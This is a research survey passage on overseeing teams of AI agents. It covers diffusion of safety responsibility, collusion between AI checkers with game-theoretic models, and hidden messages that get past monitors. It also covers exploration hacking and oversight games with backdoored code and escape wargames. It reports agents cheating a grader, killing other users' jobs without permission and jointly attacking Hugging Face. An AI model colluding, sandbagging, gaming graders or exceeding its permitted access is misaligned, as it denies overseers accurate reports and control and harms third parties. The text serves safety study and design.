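Large numbers of agents don't organise themselves. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, posted tasks on MoltBook, a social network with more than two million AI agents. On hard reasoning problems, the agents' discussions reached the right answer far less often than leading models did alone. Most posts that required agents to combine facts from several contributors, or just to continue a count, received no reply. Agents that did reply could often combine the facts correctly, so Li and colleagues attribute the failures more to a lack of interaction than to a lack of ability.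 MoltBook's agents had no duty to answer, so these results are a poor guide to how an organised team would perform.

More communication doesn't always improve a group's performance. Meluso, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks*, simulated groups of 2 to 16 simple search programs on 30 tasks. Groups whose members could interpret many of the others' actions did better when they had to coordinate decisions. When members had competing objectives, groups of specialists with a few generalists mediating between them did better. Language models might behave differently, but the result is a reason to choose a team's structure to suit its task.

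### Safety that nobody is responsible for

A team can act less safely than a single agent running on the same model. In Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues' *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Claude agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some runs used one agent for the whole job, while others used a manager that divided it among eight coders. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were told to build a program that caught at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

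No program could catch 27 of the 28 sepsis cases among the 100 test patients and also stay within the budget of $1,000 per patient. Catching 27 would cost at least $144,500 (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500), or $1,445 per patient. The budget would pay for treating only 14 patients, leaving at least half of the sepsis cases untreated. The agents knew both goals and had to decide how far to sacrifice one for the other.

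The teams' programs missed more patients than the single agents' programs did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 1 and 5 points with two other models. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how safely a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing the team on a different task.

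Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. With Mythos Preview, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to discover the danger to patients, and to fix it once they had discovered it. Agents tended to stay within their assigned parts, which is usually what their instructions require.

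They then tried different ways of organising the team. Teams did best when the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing up the work, and also made one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. The table shows the average increase in the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team, across all five models. The last column shows the increase that remains after accounting for whether any agent tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it.

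| Arrangement | Gain, in points | Gain left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Group chat | 12.5 (may be chance) | 3.2 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The lead seems to work mainly by getting someone to test and repair the whole program, while the document makes each coder more cautious. This analysis can't prove the cause, because an unusually cautious run might both test more and treat more patients. A Claude model also labelled the behaviour. The same explanation fitted the news task less well, but the combined remedy still brought teams close to single agents there, except with Opus 4.6, which kept a gap of 8 points.

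Srinivasan and colleagues tried separate reviewers, coders reviewing one another and review by the manager. None of these reliably helped, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder to take responsibility for safety didn't reliably help either. Review may have failed to help reliably because a reviewer could reject a part but could not repair the whole. For oversight, this suggests giving one agent both the duty to check the final result and the authority to change it. But if that agent runs on the same model as the coders, it will probably miss many of the same problems.

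### Agents that get in each other's way

Agents can also fail because they coordinate badly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they treat one another as tools, with clear requests and results, but struggle when they are equals with separate goals and no clear hierarchy.

Paliskara and colleagues studied this second situation by giving each user a separate agent and making the agents share a resource. They compared these teams with a single agent that served everyone. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5, with agents that could message each other. The first two rows show the value achieved as a share of the best possible value. The clinic row shows the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs.

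| Shared resource | Separate agents | One agent for everyone | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | A lead told to rank jobs by value |
| Queue for merging code | 81% | 92% | Telling agents the order of priority |
| Clinic calendar | 70.5% | 84.3% | Strict rules for booking urgent patients |

As teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent, and the share for one GPT model fell from 82 to 25 percent. GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. These runs usually scored higher than others, which is a reason not to judge a team only by its results.

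In the clinic, the problem was often that agents failed to act on information they had. In 80 percent of the cases where the facts about an urgent patient arrived over several calls and Opus 5 agents missed the deadline, some agent had all the facts by the end. Opus 5 teams succeeded more often when their agents could not message each other at all (81.0 percent against 69.5 percent), perhaps because the shared patient notes already let them communicate.

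In a fourth test, agents placed group orders and bookings. One user made a special request, and other agents often completed the order before reading the message about it. When Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed Opus 5 attempts, 46 percent honoured the request with no changes, and 73 percent did so with software that blocked an order until the agent had read its messages. Allowing only a lead to place the order made almost no difference, so a remedy for one failure may not help with another.

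Another problem is that copies of one model may all react to the same information in the same way. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents that saw the same record of an earlier success all chose the same option in each of 24 trials, leaving capacity unused. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports similar crowding after a shared traffic warning. Average journeys were under an hour for 129 of 240 people but for none of the agents.

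Randomness can keep agents from all choosing the same option. If each of ten agents independently has a 22 percent chance of choosing the neglected option, at least one will choose it 92 percent of the time. A team searching a program for faults could likewise have each agent choose its starting place at random.

Software teams also run into simpler conflicts. Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, found that when two agents changed the same file, one would usually overwrite the other's work or abandon its own. Cursor assigned a neutral agent to resolve these conflicts. Some frequently edited files also grew so large that they slowed all the agents down, because each agent added only a little code and none was responsible for the file's size.

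### Whether oversight keeps pace

Better organisation can make AI systems more capable as well as easier to check. Han's procedure for checking clues let a small model outperform one almost nine times its size, and amplification uses a group's answers to train a more capable model. Some of the added abilities are dangerous. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a study in which teams of agents exploited previously unknown flaws in real software substantially more often than single agents did. Paliskara and colleagues cite a study by Judy Hanwen Shen and colleagues in which simulated firms staffed by teams of agents were more effective but less aligned than individual agents.

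Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, list large groups of agents as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning a system more capable than large human organisations. They also expect the computing cost of a fixed AI task to fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Many more people could then run teams as large as OpenAI's, but the hours people have to supervise them would not grow to match.

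There is still a good case for developing these designs. Companies already build agent teams because they are useful, so withholding research on how to supervise them would probably not slow their progress much. The same methods can also help supervisors, who may need to find only one serious fault in a piece of work, while the team that produced it had to avoid them all. Some measures, such as appointing a safety lead, are meant specifically to make a team safer.

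Developers can often see a gain in capability immediately, because the program runs or the proof passes. A gain in oversight is harder to measure when nobody knows the right answer, so a company under competitive pressure may adopt a design for its added capability before it knows whether the supervision works.

The debate experiments described earlier had both outcomes. In Kenton and colleagues' training, adding a critic made the solver more accurate and kept the judge reliable for longer. In Wells and colleagues' training, which used a similar design, the solver improved but the judge got worse. The idea behind a design therefore doesn't determine whether it adds more capability or more control.

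Even if a team makes fewer mistakes per task than a single agent, its supervisors may fall behind because it completes more tasks. Suppose an agent completes 100 tasks a week and makes a serious error in ten of them, and reviewers catch eight. A team completes 1,000 tasks a week with half the error rate, which means 50 serious errors. To let only two through, as before, the reviewers must catch 96 percent of the errors instead of 80 percent, while checking ten times as much work.

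Oversight can keep pace with AI agents when computers can reliably check the result. After the agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another model took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and have it checked. Nobody had to read the agents' 2.7 million messages to know that the proof was right. At ten seconds per message, reading them would take one person 7,500 hours, or almost four years of full-time work.

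However, a correct proof doesn't show whether the agents behaved safely while producing it, and agents don't always do so, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. For the 1,000-agent Fermat project, Martin describes one monitor that checked every command and file change before it took effect and another that reviewed the agents' actions afterwards. The agents also had no internet access. Automated monitoring can grow with the team, but people still have to deal with the alarms. If a monitor wrongly flagged one in a thousand of 2.7 million messages, it would raise 2,700 false alarms.

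The gap is likely to be widest in work such as safety research, where computers can't fully check either the results or the agents' conduct. A team of 1,000 agents could write reports much faster than people could judge them, and AI reviewers might make the same mistakes as the agents that wrote the reports. Developers who wanted oversight to keep pace would then have to limit the team's output to what their reviewers could reliably check.

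## Collusion between AI systems meant to check each other

An AI reviewer can pass bad work because it misses the faults, or because it notices them and doesn't report them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) defines collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems and treats it as one of three ways a group of agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to work together. In conflict, they fail because their goals differ. In collusion, they cooperate when people wanted them to compete or check each other. A remedy for one failure can therefore make another worse. For example, letting agents exchange messages may help a team divide its work but also help two reviewers agree to pass each other's mistakes.

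Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors behind these failures: private information, the pattern of connections between agents, selection pressures, unstable feedback, a lack of trust or credible commitments, weak security, and goals or abilities that emerge only in the group. They point out that many oversight methods depend on the systems having different objectives, and that very few studies have tested whether these methods would still work if the systems colluded.

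### Missing a fault, tolerating it or agreeing to hide it

Suppose one AI agent writes a program with a security hole and another approves it. This may be error correlation, where the reviewer misses the hole because it has the same blind spot as the programmer. It would miss the hole even if it could earn a large reward for finding it. In tacit collusion, the reviewer detects the hole but doesn't report it, because it has learned that reviewing other agents leniently leads them to review its work leniently. In explicit collusion, the two agents communicate and agree to hide the hole.

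Developers could tell collusion from a blind spot by planting a known fault and asking the reviewer about it separately, with a reward for finding it. A reviewer that finds the fault only under these conditions doesn't have a blind spot. If the two agents still excuse each other's faults after developers cut off their messages, they don't need an explicit agreement to do so.

Pricing software provides the best-known evidence of tacit collusion. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where profit margins in markets with two competitors rose by 28 percent after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. For explicit collusion, they cite an experiment in which GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model 26 percent of the time without an equally capable overseer noticing. The older GPT-3.5 succeeded only 18 percent of the time, and GPT-4 is now long out of date, so reading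 agents' messages may be a poor way to rule out an agreement between newer models.

### Why debaters have little to gain from a deal

Since a debate's winner scores 1 and its loser 0, two debaters can't both benefit from a deal. Suppose they agree to tell the same lie and the judge picks a winner at random. Each can expect 0.5, but either could score 1 by exposing the lie. Taking turns winning doesn't help, because each would still average 0.5, the same as in honest debates between equals. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, note that debaters gain a reason to collaborate once their rewards don't add up to a constant.

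Developers control the score, but a debater may also value other outcomes. Suppose each debater values getting people to trust a faulty program at w, on top of its score. If both tell the same lie, each now expects 0.5 + w. Exposing the lie still earns 1, so they do better by lying together whenever w is more than 0.5. Irving and colleagues describe another failure, in which one debater hacks the software so that both win forever. The other debater could win by pointing this out, but only would if it preferred one honest win to endless false ones.

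Even a slight preference for the human judge to be wrong can lead every agent in a debate to lie. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models agents that know the truth but have this preference. The agents take turns choosing between two answers, seeing the earlier choices, and then argue for the answers they chose. The judge picks the answer with more support, and one of the agents that gave it, chosen at random, gets the reward. If the truth is slightly easier to argue for, an even number of agents all tell the truth, but an odd number all lie.

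With two agents, the truth wins a tie, so neither can gain by lying. With three, the last agent can break any tie between the first two, and it prefers to side with the lie. The others foresee this and lie from the start, without agreeing to do so. But an even number of agents will also all lie if the lie is slightly easier to argue for, even when they slightly prefer the person to be right.

### When two checkers can report each other

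Reviewers that check each other's work every day can trade more favors than debaters in a single contest. Suppose two AI checkers each find a serious fault in the other's work and can either report it or stay silent. If only one reports, it gets 5 points and the other gets 0. If both stay silent, each gets 3. If both report, each gets 1. In a single round, a checker scores higher by reporting, whatever the other does.

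If the checkers keep meeting, each can stay silent until the other reports it, then retaliate by reporting in every later round. Let δ be the weight that a checker gives to the next round compared with the present one. Permanent silence is worth 3/(1 − δ). Reporting now earns 5, followed by 1 in every later round. Silence is therefore at least as good if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. At exactly 0.5, both choices are worth 6. A higher weight makes lasting silence possible but not certain, since two checkers that always report each other have no reason to stop either.

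Short interactions make silence harder to sustain. If both checkers know which round is last, they will report in it, because no later round remains for retaliation. Staying silent in the round before then gains them nothing, so they will report in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If they don't know when they will stop meeting, δ includes the chance of another round, so silence can't last if that chance is below one half.

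Random pairing also discourages collusion. A checker that reports its partner gains 2 immediately and loses 2 at every later meeting with that partner, but in a pool of N checkers the two meet only once every N − 1 rounds on average. If only the reported partner retaliates, checkers will stay silent only if δ is at least 1 − 1/N. This protection disappears if checkers can see who has reported whom, because every later partner can then retaliate.

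Developers can also reward reports. A bonus of b for every report raises the required δ to (2 + b)/4. If they give the bonus only to a checker that reports alone, the required δ is (2 + b)/(4 + b), which stays below 1 for any b.

| Arrangement | Smallest δ at which silence can last |
|---|---|
| Same partner every round | 0.50 |
| Random partner, 10 checkers | 0.90 |
| Random partner, 100 checkers | 0.99 |
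| Bonus of 1 for every report | 0.75 |
| Bonus of 2 for every report | None below 1 |
| Bonus of 2 for reporting alone | 0.67 |

Rewarding every report works better in this case because it also reduces the loss from retaliation. Two checkers that always report each other then earn 3 per round, the same as if they both stayed silent. But they could also plant trivial faults for each other to find, so the reward should depend on people confirming that a fault is real and serious.

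By the same reasoning, repetition weakens debate. If debaters return to honest debate after one exposes the other's lie, they can keep up a shared lie when w is at least 0.5 × (1 − δ). With δ at 0.9, an outside interest worth 0.05 is enough, a tenth of what is needed in a single debate.

Competition authorities use similar remedies against companies. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes how the truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel to the European Commission. Other remedies include rotating staff and using sealed bids, which let a cartel member undercut the others before they notice. Idowu and colleagues propose equivalents for AI agents, such as immunity for the first agent to report collusion. They also point out that AI agents are hard to punish, because a developer can change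 an agent slightly and relaunch it as a new one.

In the experiments in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), warning agents about monitoring generally reduced collusion only slightly. One agent, implicitly instructed to collude, did so significantly more after a warning that its thoughts would be monitored. Its written reasoning looked no more suspicious than before, so a monitor reading it could have missed the change.

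### Whether many different systems would collude

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that people could safely get answers from systems far more capable than themselves, even if they trusted none of those systems individually, by arranging the systems so that deceptive collusion is very hard to establish. A later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, restates the argument and lists conditions that favour or disrupt collusion.

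| | Favours collusion | Disrupts collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Effect of one defector | Collusion survives | Collusion fails |
| Histories and goals | Similar | Different, often opposed |
| Communication | Free | Limited |
| Decisions | Repeated and visible | Single and hard to observe |
| Knowledge of the situation | Shared | Not shared |

Drexler adds that developers already have practical reasons to choose most of the conditions in the last column. Several different systems produce better proposals than one, and a range of critics catches more errors. If any single critic can expose a lie, collusion succeeds only if all of them stay silent. If each of 20 critics has a 10 percent chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one does is 88 percent when they decide independently, but only 10 percent when they always make the same choice.

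Copies of one model may well make the same decisions without communicating. Hammond and colleagues describe how an agent facing a very similar opponent might reason that the opponent will probably make the same choice, so it should pick the option that would be best if both picked it. Some decision theorists endorse this reasoning, while others object that one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's.

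In the reporting game, let c be the chance that the other checker makes the same choice. A checker that reasons in this way expects 3c from silence and c + 5(1 − c) from reporting, so it prefers silence when c is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. This holds even in a single round with no messages or possibility of retaliation. Random pairing and short interactions would then offer no protection, but a bonus of more than 2 for every report would still make reporting the better choice.

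A more general objection is that systems much more capable than their designers might find a way to cooperate that the designers didn't foresee. Drexler's conditions can't rule this out. But the objection holds only if the systems would all gain from cooperating, and designers can try to give some of them opposed goals. However, nobody can yet set models' goals precisely enough to be sure that they conflict.

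Debate fits Drexler's conditions poorly. It has only two debaters, each sees everything the other says, and they are usually copies of one model. Irving and colleagues recommend using the same model for both because a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent can't refute. They also suggest letting each debater read the other's internal computations. This would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, but it would also give the debaters a way to coordinate that people can't easily read. Drexler's argument therefore supports large, varied groups of critics much more than it supports debate between two copies.

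### When a group counts as one agent

If several systems cooperate closely enough, it may be more useful to treat them as a single agent with its own goal. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose that a group counts as one agent when we can predict what it does by assuming its joint actions are rational and goal-directed, even after someone changes the situation. The members don't need a leader, a shared plan or even the same goals.

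Their simplest example is a common two-part design for learning systems. An actor chooses whichever action a critic predicts will earn the most reward, while the critic only tries to predict accurately. Neither part aims at the actual reward, but together they behave like one agent that does. Someone who examined the parts separately would conclude that neither has an incentive to manipulate its surroundings for reward, even though the whole system has one.

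Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their countries should pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, then tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. Compared with predicting no change, this cut the error by 88.6 percent when countries used the median vote, and by 95.0 percent when they used a more elaborate rule called Vickrey–Clarke–Groves. It increased the error by 9.3 percent when one randomly chosen citizen decided for each country. How closely a group resembles a single agent can therefore depend on the rule it uses to make decisions.

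A similar test could help with AI checkers. Suppose developers raise the payoff for reporting alone from 5 to 7. Two checkers that stay silent only because they fear retaliation would still stay silent with δ at 0.9, because the weight on future payoffs needed to sustain silence rises only to 0.67. A single agent maximising their combined reward would have one of them report, since 7 + 0 is more than 3 + 3. Applying the test to real systems would be harder, because developers would have to guess the checkers' goal and find changes that distinguish it from other possible goals.

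A group can also gain a dangerous ability without becoming an agent. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment that combined a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker model that doesn't. Each model alone produced insecure code on request less than 3 percent of the time, but together they did so 43 percent of the time. The models did not collude, because a person gave each its part of the task.

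### The attack on Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 cooperated on a far larger scale, without being asked. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be hacked in the intended way. According to METR, agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for each other. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

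The agents worked out the answers to their tasks within hours. But they believed, apparently wrongly, that an automated grader would also check how they found them. They spent much of their effort trying to fool this grader, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked.

The agents divided up the work much as a company might. One agent with a large budget became a coordinator. It took over the notes of the agent that had started the board, then sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the board's total while it was active. Agents often passed parts of their assignments on to others, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. During the attack, other coordinators assigned agents to separate lines of work. The agents also developed rules for who owned a task and who could pause or veto an action, but these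 rules didn't always work. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan, received none and went ahead.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes pressured them. Many volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own chances, so they may have had little to lose, but at least one gave up a very large remaining budget.

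METR had an AI reader sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Agents could have more than one reason. The reader found that 97 cited getting information about the grader or access to it, 89 cited getting solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 cited gaining shared infrastructure or credentials. It found that 25 mentioned an assignment or the division of labour, and only 21 mentioned helping peers or the group. The investigators had no time to check these classifications in detail.

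Helping peers was more prominent in what agents did after joining the board. They usually shared discoveries that brought no clear benefit to their own tasks, and METR saw little sign of agents trying to benefit without contributing. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

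### Helping peers and checking them

The incident is strong evidence that AI agents may help one another do things they know to be forbidden, even when no person has told them to. It also shows that having many agents is not enough to prevent collusion. A single warning to OpenAI might have ended the attack, but METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting people, and none did. One agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, but it didn't report the others. Some agents thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. Drexler's argument that one defector can break up a conspiracy therefore depends on the defector having somewhere to report and a reason to do so.

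However, OpenAI had not assigned these agents to check each other. They had no reward for reporting, and one agent's success did not harm the others, so they lacked the conflict of interest that debate relies on. Most other conditions also favoured cooperation. About 95 percent of the agents ran on the same internal research model, many had the same problem, and they could see one another's messages for days. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in certain cases. The agents may also have mistaken messages from peers for legitimate instructions.

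The 1,200 agents were also only those that had found the board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. Over 90 percent of the agents active on the board during the main attack joined the attack, but this is weak evidence of what agents that hadn't found the board would have done, and even weaker evidence of what other models would do.

In one small episode, however, an agent wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, and asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. So an agent in this group could restrain a peer that asked for its judgement, even while both took part in a much more serious violation.

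METR's AI readers, which ran on the same model as some of the attackers, came closer to acting as checkers. METR worried that reading the transcripts might have made the readers more inclined to collude. A proper test would plant known faults in one agent's work and assign a second agent to review it. Researchers could then vary whether the reviewer is a copy of the first agent, whether the two can communicate, whether they will interact again, and how reports are rewarded.

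## Supervisors in a chain and the case for safety

People who can't check a very capable AI system directly might be able to check it through a chain of supervisors. They would first check a modestly capable system until they trusted it, then use it to help check a somewhat stronger one, which would help check a third. Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling both rely on this idea. Each step covers only a small difference in ability, but one mistake can undermine every later step, because a wrongly trusted system then helps people decide whether to trust the next one.

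If each of five links independently holds with probability 0.9, the whole chain holds with probability 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. If the links are dependent, this probability can be as high as 90 percent, when they share a single weakness and always fail together, or as low as 50 percent, when no two of them ever fail together.

A weakness shared between links does less damage to a chain than separate weaknesses, but a weakness shared between a safeguard and its backup can make the backup useless. Suppose each link in a five-link chain has two safeguards, either of which is enough, and each safeguard works 90 percent of the time. The chain would hold 95 percent of the time if all the safeguards failed independently, but only 59 percent of the time if the two in each link always failed together.

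Later links may also be weaker. The chain's reliability depends on the chance that the fourth link, for example, holds once the first three have held, and success with weak systems may not predict that chance well. If the chances for the five links were 95, 90, 85, 80 and 70 percent, the whole chain would hold about 41 percent of the time.

### Rating supervisors in games

Nobody has such figures for real supervision. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated them for four games between language models, calling the supervisor the Guard and its opponent the Houdini. The last column gives the Guards' estimated success against a Houdini whose general ability is 400 points higher than that of the first Guard in the chain.

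| Game | Houdini | Guard | Guard's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | One secret killer among the players | Five villagers who discuss and vote | 13.5% |
| Debate | Two debaters with assigned answers | A judge who picks a winner | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hides a fault in a program that a chosen input triggers | Inspects the program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Plays an AI trying to escape from a company | Plays the company's monitor | 9.4% |

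The points are Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns wins and losses into a measure of skill. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Engels and colleagues gave each model two ratings in each game, one as a Guard and one as a Houdini. A Guard wins half its games against a Houdini with the same rating, and one in eleven against a Houdini rated 400 points higher. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They then fitted lines to see how quickly skill in each role rose with general ability.

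These lines let them calculate how many steps a chain should have. In the simplest case, both roles gain one point of skill for each point of general ability. Let D be the total gap in general ability that the chain must cover, and A the Guard's advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability. A chain of n equal steps succeeds with probability

[1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400)]^(−n)

More steps make each game easier, but the Guards must win all of them. If D is 800 and A is 400, the best choice is four steps:

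| Steps | Chance that every Guard wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% |
| 2 | 25.0% |
| 3 | 31.9% |
| 4 | 33.3% |
| 5 | 32.6% |
| 10 | 23.0% |

Without the Guard's advantage, extra steps would only lower the success rate, from 1.0 percent with one step to 0.8 percent with two. For the four real games, Engels and colleagues put the fitted lines into a more general version of the formula and tried every number of steps from 1 to 20, so the success rates for these games already assume the best chain.

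A judge who picked a side at random would win Debate half the time, so its result is less impressive than it looks beside the others. The figures are also extrapolations to a 400-point gap, since the models' general ratings ran only from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points. All of these models are long out of date.

Backdoor Code shows how misleading a rating can be. Stronger Houdinis won more often only because they more often wrote a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no better at getting past the Guard. The Houdini's rating therefore mostly measured programming skill, which would stop adding wins once every backdoor worked. Every program that reached the Guard contained a backdoor, so a Guard that flagged everything would have won every time, whereas a real supervisor also has to approve honest work.

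A bigger problem is that Engels and colleagues told the Houdinis to deceive, whereas a developer doesn't know whether a system is deceptive, careless or honest, and much of supervision is finding out. In their calculation, they also treat a defeated Houdini as a trustworthy Guard for the next game, even though catching a model hiding a backdoor is a reason not to trust it. Developers would have to retrain the model and then establish that the retraining had worked, which none of the games measured.

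I would not read the success rates as estimates for real supervision, though the games may still help in comparing designs.

Engels and colleagues recommend looking for tasks in which the supervisor starts with an advantage and improves more with general ability than the system it supervises. Debate met the second condition on three of the four question sets they tried, where more capable models were better judges but not more successful debaters.

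### The premises of a safety case

A developer deciding whether to use a particular system needs more than a win rate. Several AI companies have promised to write safety cases for future systems, or documents much like them. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. UK AISI's 2025 sketch, by Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving, outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours, on a job that would take people a week or two, and sends back a paper. Developers then reset the data centre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking data. The argument has four premises:

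1. Training has made the system good at debate.
2. A system that is good at debate is honest, meaning that its answers are nearly always correct.
3. The system stays honest while people are using it.
4. The setting can tolerate the few errors that remain.

If each premise had an independent 90 percent chance of being true, all four would be true 66 percent of the time. A chain of five links, each with its own four premises, would hold only 12 percent of the time. But the links would probably use the same debate method, so their premises would tend to be true or false together.

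Reinforcement learning can make a system good at debate only if the system tries good strategies, because it can't strengthen behaviour that never occurs. Suppose a model could earn more reward by admitting a certain kind of flaw, and does so once in 1,000 attempts. Over 100,000 attempts, training would include about 100 admissions and could make them more common. A model that avoided these admissions to keep such flaws hidden might make one only once in a billion attempts, so the same training would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including even one. Deliberately avoiding behaviour so that training can't reinforce it is called exploration hacking. It is hard to notice because the reward levels off, just as it does when a model has nothing left to learn.

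UK AISI suggests several ways to detect exploration hacking. Developers could freeze Alice, the debater that proposes answers, and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't holding back. But the sketch trains one system to play both roles, so Bob might hold back too. Developers could also have a trusted model make many attempts and keep the best, which gives a minimum for what the system should be able to achieve. A trusted model is likely to be weaker, however, so this minimum could be far too low. UK AISI says it doesn't yet know how to rule out exploration hacking and calls this a major gap.

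Even a perfect debater may not be honest. UK AISI compares debate with an imaginary process in which people consider every possible argument and counterargument. For debate to be honest, it has to reach nearly the same answers as this process, which requires arguments that survive small mistakes. The process has to reach the truth, and it may not, since experts can't always defend a sound judgement step by step. A debater can also use a word in different senses in different parts of an argument, and the version of debate in the sketch has no check for this.

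Judges' mistakes also weaken the safety case, and UK AISI expects good human input to be among its hardest parts. These mistakes affect the search for exploration hacking too, because a system that explores every strategy will find the judge's weaknesses along with the good arguments, as critics did in the training experiments described earlier. Thorough exploration is therefore useful only if the reward is reliable.

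To keep the system honest in use, developers would keep putting all its answers and actions through debate and retraining it on the results. This limits the damage from a change in behaviour but doesn't prevent the change. If developers retrain after every k actions and no action can do more than ρ harm, a system that suddenly turns bad can do up to ρk harm before developers retrain it. Developers would check the finished paper more strictly, using it only if it passed several debates in a row. If a false paper had a 20 percent chance of surviving each debate and the results were independent, it would survive five debates about three times in 10,000. But a paper whose flaw the judge can't recognise would survive all five.

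The premise that the setting tolerates errors depends on how they are distributed. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions per run and 0.1 percent of them are bad. If the bad actions are spread evenly, each run has ten, which may be too few for serious sabotage. But an agent that behaved perfectly in 999 runs and badly throughout the thousandth would have the same average. Developers would need to limit errors in each run, not just on average. UK AISI also recognises that copies of the agent in different runs might coordinate without communicating, because they are the same system.

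UK AISI concludes that the argument is not strong with current techniques, and that its assumption about tolerable errors will probably fail for the most dangerous systems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more broadly for mostly trying to justify a system after developers have built it, whereas engineers in safety-critical industries use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. The criticism only partly applies to UK AISI's sketch, because the sketch is meant to identify missing research and includes training during use.

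### What correct answers leave open

Even if all four premises were true, the system would still have some freedom in how it reached correct answers. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. By choosing which true evidence to present, a debater can prove that it is and also suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge reaches the right verdict on the bridge but may also blame the maintenance crew, although nobody asked who was at fault and no opponent disputed the suggestion.

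Holland and colleagues analyse a narrower version of this in doubly-efficient debate, where Alice predicts the probability of each step's outcome. She can send a hidden yes-or-no message by shifting all her predictions slightly up for yes or down for no. Her chance of winning barely changes if the shift is below 1/(2,400K), where K measures how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her predictions.

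The leaked information grows with the square of the shift times the number of steps. Suppose the true probabilities are all close to one half, and an observer knows them. After 10,000 steps, the observer could guess the message correctly about 53 percent of the time, hardly better than chance. After a million steps, that rises to about 80 percent. This leak therefore matters mainly in very long debates. The choice of evidence in the bridge example could have a much larger effect in a short debate, though the theorem doesn't measure it.

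As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge the average error over the last W steps as well as the error at a single step. This can expose a steady shift of 1/(d√W), so a shift of 1/(16d) takes a window of 256 steps to expose. Checking the whole window takes the judge more work. A debater could also avoid the test by shifting some predictions up and others down in a pattern that the observer knows, since the average error would then stay close to zero. The test also does not address a debater who chooses true evidence to create a particular impression.

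### AI systems that do the safety research

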